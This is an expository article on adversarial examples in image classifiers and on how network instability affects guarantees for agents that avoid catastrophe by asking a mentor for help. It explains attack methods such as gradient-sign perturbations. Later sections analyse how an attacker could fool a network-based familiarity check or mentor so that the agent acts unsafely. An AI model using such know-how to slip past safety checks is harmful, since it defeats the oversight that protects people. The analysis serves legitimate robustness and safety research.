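# Adversarial examples as evidence against local generalization in deep networks

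## What adversarial examples are and what local generalization means

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning system give a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. The best-known examples are images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had labelled correctly. A viewer can hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals, but AlexNet labelled the altered ones "ostrich".

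That paper named adversarial examples, but it did not describe the first attack on a learned classifier. Spammers and researchers had been getting past spam filters for years, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already used a similar search to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared earlier in 2013.

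Szegedy and colleagues interpreted their examples as evidence against "local generalization", the expectation that a network treats near-identical inputs alike. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that a learning agent can avoid catastrophe under certain conditions. One condition, which they also call local generalization, is roughly that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Whether the evidence against the first idea also counts against the second depends on exactly how each is defined.

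### Images as points, and the distance between them

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with intensities from 0 to 1, so it can be represented as a vector of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, take 3,072 numbers each. A classifier is a function f that maps every such vector x to one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for each label and outputting the label with the highest score. The classifier divides the input space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the search for adversarial examples as the geometric problem of finding two close points in different regions.

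Calling two images close requires a measure of distance. If r is the pixel-by-pixel change between an image x and its altered version x + r, its Euclidean norm, written ‖r‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or ordinary straight-line distance. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, however many pixels change. The two norms can differ a good deal. Turning one black MNIST pixel white has size 1 under both, but shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a maximum norm of only 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74.

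For a given norm, the stable radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input for which the network gives a different answer. This is the size of the smallest r for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x). Network stability means that a network gives the same answer throughout a small neighborhood of an input. It holds out to a distance ε exactly when the stable radius is at least ε.

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a limit on how fast the scores change gives a lower bound on the stable radius. A function g is Lipschitz with constant K if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so its output changes by at most K times the change in its input. Suppose that at x the highest score exceeds every other label's score by at least m, and that each of these differences is Lipschitz with constant K. At a distance d from x, each difference is still at least m − Kd,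 which is positive when d < m/K. The stable radius is therefore at least m/K.

Szegedy and colleagues bounded constants of this kind for each layer of AlexNet, since the constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Their bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is nearly 800,000. A bound that loose guarantees almost nothing. They noted that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

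### What Szegedy and colleagues expected, and what they found

In the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, "local generalization" means that for some small radius ε around a training image x, a network gives a high probability of the correct class to every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. Deep-learning researchers had argued that stacking many layers lets a network also generalize to inputs far from anything in its training set. For example, two images of the same object from different viewpoints share a label even though their pixels differ greatly. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that researchers making this argument took local generalization, the easier case, for granted. The same smoothness assumption underlies many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that label a new input by its similarity to stored examples.

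To test local generalization, Szegedy et al. picked an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest r (in Euclidean norm) such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimized c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is small when the network gives l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the length of r is penalized. They searched over c for a solution that changed the network's label to l. Because this procedure can miss shorter changes, the distances it returns are upper limits on the true stable radius.

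The search succeeded on every image and every network they tried. On MNIST they reported the size of a change as its root-mean-square value per pixel, which is the Euclidean norm divided by 28. Two small networks, each with a test error of about 1.6%, fell to 0% accuracy at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 1.7 in Euclidean norm. They also tested Gaussian noise, adding an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel. This noise has a Euclidean norm of about 28 and leaves the digits hardly legible. Yet 51% of the noisy digits still got the right label, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

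A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the networks, so depth was not the only cause of the failures and may not have been a cause at all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complained that people had read the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

To test whether the errors were accidents of a single training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Altered digits that a network trained on one half always misclassified produced an error rate of only 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other half, compared with about 2% on unaltered digits. Enlarging the same alterations to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. So networks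 trained on different images share some of the directions of change that cause errors, though most of the smallest alterations that fool one network do not fool another.

They pictured these errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They suggested that the errors might be extremely rare and yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image, but they did not know how common the errors were. The errors cannot be dense in the mathematical sense, because a network's scores vary continuously, so any correctly labelled image that is off the boundary is surrounded by a region where the network gives the same label.

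Adversarial examples also don't seem to lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and, for each, found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of those directions. The distance stayed small and grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is consistent with a boundary that stays near the image across a broad region. Fifty directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space, so the errors could still be rare even if they are extensive.

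### How large a stable radius has to be

Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and some inputs lie close to it. The existence of a nearby input with a different label therefore doesn't show that a network fails to generalize locally. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in Euclidean norm. A classifier that gets both right must change its label within 1.42 of at least one of them, which is less than the average distance of 1.7 at which the networks of 2013 failed. Most digits have more room than this extreme pair, but 1.7 is not a negligible distance on MNIST. The altered digits are evidence against the networks because people still read them as the originals.

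The case is stronger with photographs. The average change that defeated AlexNet was 0.0065 per value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On an image of 150,528 values, a common size for such networks, that comes to a Euclidean norm of about 2.5. By comparison, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple through a change of norm 19. Goodfellow and colleagues used a firmer standard, based on the precision of the image. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a change below that in maximum norm. They changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a later network than AlexNet, with a change about the size of the smallest bit.

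The 2013 finding thus concerns the size of the stable radius, which in these networks was small compared with the differences that matter for the task. Its size depends heavily on training. Researchers now usually fix a radius in advance and report robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines as the share of test images that keep the correct label under every change within that radius. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in maximum norm. A standard network in that paper's comparison labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data, enlarges the stable radius. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained models for the same radius, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% ordinary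 accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is an upper limit, because testers run a fixed set of attacks and a stronger one might succeed where those fail.

A change of 8/255 is small, though a careful viewer can sometimes notice it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that such changes average 0.067 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. Trimming two pixels and resizing the picture scores 0.074, and resaving it as a nearly lossless JPEG scores 0.006.

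### When an altered input counts as an error

Calling a network's answer to an altered image wrong assumes that the alteration did not change the correct answer. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the altered image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common definitions of an adversarial example: f(x′) ≠ f(x), where the network's answer changes; f(x′) ≠ c(x), where its answer differs from the original image's true label; and f(x′) ≠ c(x′), where its answer differs from the altered image's true label. Only the third is an error in the full sense, and researchers can rarely measure it because nobody has labelled the altered image. All three definitions agree if the network was right about the original and the alteration did not change the true label. In practice, experimenters reuse the original image's label, which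 Goodfellow defends as a cheap substitute for asking people.

The substitute can fail because a change that is small in norm can still change an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also attacked a network that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 in maximum norm. Working by hand within that limit, they altered digits so that people read them as different ones. The network agreed with the human readers only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original labels.

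A limit of 0.4 is large, nearly half the range from black to white. The problem is smaller at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, but it remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images and estimated that about 10% no longer fit their original label. Their study was small, and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, and such attacks tend to fool people more. If a tenth of the images are invalid, that may matter when a network scores 75%, but it would explain only a small part of the errors when a network scores zero.

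### Two claims under one name

Network stability is a property of a trained function, and testing it means searching near a given input for another input that the network answers differently. Local generalization of risk, the condition that Plaut and colleagues use, concerns a mentor. The mentor is a supervisor whom an agent can ask what to do and whose choices it learns from. The condition assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. This assumption is about the mentor and the consequences of actions, and it doesn't involve a network.

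A small change to an input can change a network's answer while the correct answer stays the same, or the reverse. Suppose a human driver supervises a robotic car and brakes for a pedestrian. If the next camera frame differs from the last only by an invisible pattern of pixel changes, braking is as safe as before, even if a network now labels the pedestrian a mailbox. Now suppose two frames differ only in the colour of a distant traffic light, which occupies a few pixels. A network may give the same answer for both, while the action that was safe in the first frame causes a crash in the second. The redrawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues are a laboratory example of this second case, because the correct label changed but the network's answer did not.

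Calling something an adversarial example assumes something close to the second claim. In a genuine example, the network's answer changes between two neighboring inputs, and this counts as an error only because the correct answer is the same for both.

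## Where a neural network enters guarantees against catastrophe

Many learning algorithms with proven guarantees learn by trying every action and settling on whatever works. This approach fails when one bad action does irreparable harm, such as causing a fatal car crash. Plaut and colleagues call such errors catastrophes and let the agent learn by asking a mentor instead. Their model has no neural network. A network is involved only if someone uses one to build the agent, the mentor or the test that decides when to ask. The effect of the network's instability depends on which of these it is used for.

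### The model

At each of T time steps, the agent receives an input x, a vector of n numbers that describes its situation, and either picks an action from a finite list or asks the mentor. The mentor answers with π^m(x), where π^m is a fixed policy that maps situations to actions. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe for the whole run. The agent's goal is to make this product large.

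The agent never observes a payoff, so the mentor's answers are its only source of information. This matches the real world, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as T grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that the average regret per step approach zero. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs an extra risk of 1/T at every step. The average extra risk vanishes, but the chance of surviving all T steps is (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37% for large T. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also approach zero, since otherwise it could ask every time. The mentor need not be optimal, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues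 suggest that it may be better to avoid that application.

### What the assumption constrains

Local generalization of risk is the assumption that some number L exists such that, for every pair of situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

μ(x, π^m(x)) is the safety, in situation x, of the action the mentor would choose there. μ(x, π^m(x′)) is the safety, still in x, of the action the mentor would choose in x′. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two situations, and L sets how fast the second action's safety can fall below the first's as that distance grows. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality holds trivially once L‖x − x′‖ reaches 1. The vector x can be any numerical encoding of the situation, and whether the assumption is plausible depends heavily on the encoding.

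The inequality contains only μ and π^m, so no fact about the agent's own network can make it true or false.

If the mentor chooses the same action at x and x′, the left side is zero and the inequality holds however dangerous that action is. The assumption therefore constrains the mentor only where its choice changes. If the mentor brakes at x and drives on at x′, a distance d away, then braking and driving on at x must differ in safety by at most Ld. So the mentor may switch actions between nearby situations only where the switch makes little difference to safety.

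Local generalization of risk follows from a more familiar smoothness condition. Suppose that for each fixed action the payoff is Lipschitz in the situation with constant L, and that the mentor always picks the safest action. If the action the mentor chose at x′ is used at x instead, its payoff is at most L‖x − x′‖ lower than it was at x′. At x′, that action was at least as safe as the one the mentor would choose at x, whose payoff also differs by at most L‖x − x′‖ between the two situations. The total loss compared with the mentor's choice at x is therefore at most 2L‖x − x′‖, so local generalization holds with constant 2L. The converse fails, because a mentor who always takes the same action satisfies local generalization however abruptly the risks change.

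### Why the agent can't do without it

Plaut and colleagues proved that without this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor never would. In their proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The mentor takes action 1 inside one short interval and action 0 everywhere else. The agent is safe as long as it matches the mentor, but a single mismatch causes a catastrophe.

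For example, suppose the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the mentor's special interval is one of them, chosen at random. Over a million steps, about 100 inputs land in that section. An agent that asks 100 times has at most a 1% chance of having asked there. If it plays 0 wherever it has not asked, it fails on the special section. If it ever tries 1 in a section where it has not asked, it is almost certainly outside the special section and fails at once. Local generalization of risk excludes this world because safety jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the special section.

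The guarantee needs more than local generalization. If the mentor's policy can be any function, a wrong action in the middle of a small section of the input space does only a little harm, but the agent can't use the mentor's choice in one section to predict the choice in the next. Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent that rarely asks for help then makes so many of these small errors that its regret still approaches 1. They therefore also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

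The guarantees use two measures of how simple a class of policies is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent, choosing inputs one at a time, can force on the best possible learner. For example, rules of the form "take action 1 above some threshold" on the interval from 0 to 1 have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose the next input from the range where the learner does not yet know the correct action.

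A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the guarantee even if an opponent picks every input. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that the environment draws each input from a distribution that gives no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 0.01, a region with a baseline probability of one in a million can get a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The environment may change the distribution at every step in response to the agent's past actions, but it can't concentrate the distribution on a single point.

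### The algorithm and its bound

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, built an agent around a default learner, which can be any algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when errors are cheap. In their worked example it is a weighted vote among candidate policies. The agent asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. At each step the agent then does the following:

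1. The default learner proposes an action a for the current situation x.
2. The agent searches its record of earlier queries for a situation x′ within a distance ε of x in which the mentor chose that same action a.
3. If the record contains one, the agent takes a.
4. If it doesn't, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds x and that action to the record.

The search in step 2 is the familiarity check. It looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor took the same action. The action has to match because the mentor braking a moment ago in an almost identical scene is no evidence that driving on is safe.

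Suppose the agent does not ask, and its action a differs from the one the mentor would have chosen. The record then contains some x′ with π^m(x′) = a and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, so the payoff μ(x, a) equals μ(x, π^m(x′)). By local generalization of risk, μ(x, π^m(x′)) ≥ μ(x, π^m(x)) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ μ(x, π^m(x)) − Lε. The agent's payoff is therefore at most Lε below the mentor's. When the agent does ask, it copies the mentor and gets the same payoff.

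If the default learner's proposal differs from the mentor's choice at no more than R steps in expectation, the expected losses add up to at most LεR. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 falls by no more than the total decrease in its factors, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is also within LεR of the mentor's. For example, if L = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and R = 20, each mistake made without asking the mentor adds at most 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the whole run adds at most 10 percentage points.

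A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but makes the agent ask more often, because it needs a denser record. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and let the default learner ask about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times. Apart from a logarithmic factor, LεR then shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), while the number of queries grows more slowly than T. Both rates get much worse as n grows. The paper also shows that such an agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when its actions have lasting effects. This result assumes a limit on how differently the world can evolve from x under the mentor's own action and under a borrowed one, so this assumption is also about the world and the mentor.

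The agent never sees payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them. The follow-up paper uses this to show that one run of the algorithm satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumption. But it also means that the agent gets no sign when the assumption fails.

### A network as the default learner

Neither paper works out what happens when a neural network with adversarial examples fills one of the roles in this algorithm, so one has to infer it from the theorems.

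Suppose the default learner is a network that usually proposes braking for pedestrians, but an imperceptible change to the camera frame makes it propose driving on. If the mentor has never chosen to drive on in a situation within ε of this one, the agent asks the mentor and brakes, so the only effect of the change is one query. If the mentor has done so, the agent drives on, but by the assumption this is at most Lε less safe than what the mentor would do. The derivation of the Lε limit used no property of the default learner, so the limit holds even for a network that is unstable everywhere or picks actions at random. An attacker with complete control of the network's output can therefore only make the agent ask the mentor or take an action at most Lε less safe than the mentor's.

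This protection applies to single steps, but the total loss also depends on R, which the proofs bound for particular learning algorithms that are not neural networks. If a network disagrees with the mentor on a fixed share p of steps, however long it learns, the bound on the total loss becomes LεpT, which grows with T for the ε given above. Making ε shrink faster than 1/T would bring the total down, but the record would then need so many entries that the bound on queries would exceed T, and the agent might ask at every step. The agent can therefore tolerate an unstable network at any given moment, but the network's mistakes must become rare over a long run. Whether they do depends on how often the agent meets inputs where the network is unstable. If an attacker alters every frame, as in a test of robust accuracy, a standard image classifier is wrong nearly every time and R is close to T.

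Suppose the known class of mentor policies consists of every policy that a network of a certain design can compute. Even a tiny network can compute any threshold rule on a single input, and a class that contains all threshold rules has infinite Littlestone dimension, so the guarantee against an opponent who picks every input can't cover it. The guarantee for σ-smooth inputs can still cover it if its VC dimension is finite. σ-smoothness limits how often the environment can steer the agent into a small region, including one where its network errs.

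### A network as the mentor

The mentors in these papers' examples are people, such as a doctor who oversees a robotic surgeon. People are slow and scarce, so in his 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut considers having another AI system supervise instead. He objects that if the supervisor misgeneralizes, the original problem returns. The inequality shows more precisely what goes wrong when the supervisor misgeneralizes on an adversarial example.

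Suppose braking for a pedestrian has a payoff of 0.999 and driving on has a payoff of 0.4, both in a camera frame x′ and in an imperceptibly altered copy x. A network that serves as the mentor outputs "brake" at x′ and "drive on" at x, so its output switches somewhere on the straight line between the two frames. Two points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together, while the payoffs of the two outputs still differ by 0.599. No finite L satisfies the inequality for all such pairs, so a single adversarial example of this kind makes the assumption false.

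Real frames are digital, so two different frames must differ by at least one brightness step in one value, a distance of 1/255. This helps only slightly. Changing x′ into x one such step at a time must still flip the answer at some point, so L has to be at least 0.599 × 255, or about 153. With that L, the limit on the loss from borrowed advice exceeds 1 at any distance above about 0.0065. The agent could then never borrow advice in practice, because the two frames would have to differ by only a single brightness step in at most two values.

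The assumption allows human mentors to switch between actions, as long as they switch where both actions are about equally safe. For example, a driver who comes up behind a parked truck might slow down in one case and change lanes in a nearly identical one, with little difference in risk. A mentor can also be badly wrong and still satisfy the assumption, provided that the mentor is wrong in the same way throughout a neighborhood. But the assumption excludes a switch between a safe action and a dangerous one within a region where the risk of each action hardly changes. An adversarial example causes this kind of switch in a network that acts as the mentor.

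The harm takes two forms, only one of which adds to the regret. If the agent asks the mentor at the altered frame x, the mentor answers "drive on" and the agent obeys. That may cause a crash, but it adds nothing to the regret, because the mentor would have done the same. The agent also records x with the answer "drive on". When it later meets the unaltered frame x′ and its default learner proposes driving on, the familiarity check allows the action because of the recorded entry. The mentor would have braked at x′, so this step adds 0.599 to the regret instead of Lε. One bad answer can cause this error repeatedly, in any later situation within ε of x where the default learner proposes driving on.

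The assumption covers every pair of situations, but the proof applies it only when the agent compares the current situation with a recorded one. If the mentor is a network and the agent seldom encounters its bad answers, the bound would therefore weaken less than the strict failure of the assumption suggests. Let V be the expected number of steps on which the agent relies on a recorded answer that violates the inequality for the chosen L. Each such step adds at most 1 to the total loss, so the total is at most LεR + V. This sum can approach zero only if V does, so the agent must expect fewer than one such step over the whole run.

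### A network as the familiarity check

The algorithm needs the exact distance from the current situation to the nearest recorded one with the proposed action, but it doesn't need L or access to the encoding in which the assumption holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the system has previously received, and they note that building one is a major open problem. In practice, the detector would probably be a neural network or would compare situations using features that a network computes.

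If such a check labels a familiar situation as new, the agent only asks an unnecessary question. Labeling a new situation as familiar is worse, because the agent then acts without asking and the distance in the derivation is no longer at most ε. The loss can be as large as L times the true distance to the recorded situation, and if that product is 1 or more, the derivation places no limit on the loss. The familiarity check guards against errors by an unstable default learner, but nothing later in the algorithm catches the check's own errors.

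A familiarity check needs more than a stable network. Suppose the check compares features φ(x) that are Lipschitz with constant K. Similar situations then get similar features, which spares the agent some needless queries. But safety requires that different situations get different features. If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ for some constant C, an agent that applies the threshold ε to the features loses at most LCε when it makes a mistake without asking. A network that gave every input the same features would be perfectly stable, with K = 0, but the check would classify every input as familiar. The very stable network that missed the redrawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues illustrates this risk.

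A small K still helps against an attacker. Suppose a new situation lies at a feature distance m from the nearest relevant entry in the record, with m greater than ε, so that the agent would ask. To stop the agent from asking, an attacker has to move the features by at least m − ε, which requires changing the input by at least (m − ε)/K, whereas in an unstable network a tiny change may be enough.

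Familiarity checks can also fail without an attacker. In his research agenda, Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared several rules for when to do so. Two established kinds of out-of-distribution detector did no better than handing over control at random. The two best rules were to ask when the network gave a low probability to its own preferred action, and to ask at random at each step. Asking at random worked because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no damage and the agent could still get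 help later.

This result comes from one game, and Plaut suspects that the shift was unusually subtle for such detectors, since only a small yellow object had moved. But small changes in the image that alter which action is right matter most for the familiarity check, because the algorithm's safety depends on the check detecting them.

Engineers might well use a single network for two of these roles, using its last layer to propose the action and its inner features to measure familiarity. The argument that an unstable default learner does limited harm depends on the familiarity check still working when the learner fails. If the learner and the check share features, one change to the input might both flip the proposed action and move the features close to those of a recorded situation in which the mentor chose the new action.

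### When the assumption covers the policy itself

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor. The agent has a fixed policy from earlier training and chooses at each step whether to follow it ("commit") or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent observes a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains. The origin of the input space represents a completely familiar situation, where committing earns a positive reward, and inputs farther from the origin are less familiar.

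Liaw and Plaut assume that r(x), the reward from committing at x, is Lipschitz, so |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Their agent abstains outside a ball around the origin whose radius grows slowly with T. It divides the ball into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. It commits in a cube until that average is more negative than noise and the variation of r within the cube could explain. Regret now means the shortfall from the best choice between committing and abstaining at each input. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero.

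The inequality resembles local generalization of risk, but it now depends on the agent's own policy. If the policy is a network f, and u(x, y) is the reward for action y in situation x, then r(x) = u(x, f(x)). Suppose f brakes at x′ and drives on at an imperceptibly altered x. Each action has the same consequences in both situations, but r drops sharply from x′ to x because the action changes. An adversarial example for the network is therefore direct evidence against the assumption, unless the two actions are about equally good. In the model with a mentor, the same flip in the network's output would have led the agent to ask the mentor or to lose at most Lε.

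Suppose the network f has a continuous output, such as a steering angle, and is Lipschitz with constant K. Suppose also that u changes by at most A times the change in the situation plus B times the change in the action. Then r is Lipschitz with constant A + BK, so network stability, in the sense of a small K, helps make the assumption hold. The provable bound on K may be too large to be useful, as the layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet was. This matters because the algorithm, unlike the one with a mentor, has to know L. If its L is far too large, it allows for so much variation within a cube that it may never conclude that committing there is harmful.

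If the agent's L is too small for the network, the agent can miss a catastrophe inside a cube that looks good. Suppose committing earns 0.5 at almost every point of a cube but −1,000 at unstable points that make up one ten-thousandth of it. The average reward is still about 0.4, so the agent keeps committing. The Lipschitz assumption rules out such cubes in the proof. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real rewards may be smooth only in pieces, or not smooth at all, though they do not connect this with adversarial examples. When a network chooses from a finite list of actions, the rewards will usually be smooth only in pieces, with a possible jump wherever the network's choice changes.

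## The linearity explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they arise because the networks are too linear. In this explanation, which was standard for some years, a network's scores change smoothly but very fast around an image, so adversarial examples can occur without isolated pockets of error.

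### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and someone may change each coordinate of x by at most ε. The score increases most when every coordinate changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and decreases most when every coordinate changes by ε in the opposite direction. In both cases each coordinate contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If ε and the average absolute value of the weights stay fixed, the shift grows in proportion to n.

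For example, if a photograph has 150,528 values, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value changes by one brightness step (1/255), the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log odds between the two labels, that is enough to take the classifier from 95% confidence in one label to 95% confidence in the other. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the same weights and changes would shift the score by only 0.03.

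This score is Lipschitz in the maximum norm with constant K = ‖w‖₁, here about 1,505. Because the score is linear, the margin divided by K is the exact stable radius, not just a lower bound. At 95% confidence the score is about 2.95, so the stable radius is 2.95/1,505, or roughly 0.002, which is half a brightness step.

### From linear scores to networks

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are linear within each of many regions of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers prefer ReLUs because they are easy to train, and tune older, S-shaped units to stay in their nearly linear range for the same reason.

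If a network is nearly linear out to a distance ε from x, its loss J satisfies J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x) for changes η of that size. The gradient ∇J(x) lists the slope of the loss in each coordinate and takes the place of w. The most damaging change is then η = ε·sign(∇J(x)), which takes one gradient computation to find. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method.

The method also tests the explanation, because the step would often fail if the gradient changed a lot between x and x + η. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, which is piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

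These figures are from 2014, and the MNIST changes are large. A change of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean norm of 7, more than twice the distance between the closest 4 and 9. People can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white. The step's success shows only that the slope at x still leads to an error at that distance, not that the networks are linear over it. To examine linearity more directly, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the sign direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

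Linearity would also explain why one altered image often fools several networks. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, their gradients point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then tested them on a linear classifier and on a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. When both the maxout network and the model being tested erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped, since an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

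### Networks with random weights

Theorists later proved a version of the argument for untrained networks. The simplest case is a linear score whose weight vector w points in a random direction. When the input dimension n is high, w is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so the size of w·x is typically only ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. The decision boundary therefore lies about ‖x‖/√n from x. For a photograph of 150,528 values, that distance is about 0.26% of the image's norm.

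Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial changes about this small, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their theorem holds for any fixed input and most draws of the weights, so it traces the instability to the network and not to the data. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the narrowing condition for networks with one hidden layer and nearly any width. If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √n, three things hold with high probability:

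- The output f(x) is no larger than some constant that doesn't depend on n.
- The gradient at x is no shorter than some constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √n.

A step of constant length along the gradient flips the output's sign, even though the input has norm √n. In simulations with more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, one step flipped the sign for every sample.

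Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended it to convolutional networks, though with smooth units in place of ReLUs. The fixed depth matters because, as Bartlett and colleagues also proved, a sufficiently deep random ReLU network can be almost constant and therefore have no adversarial examples. The decision boundaries of random networks can also become exponentially more curved with depth, according to *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016).

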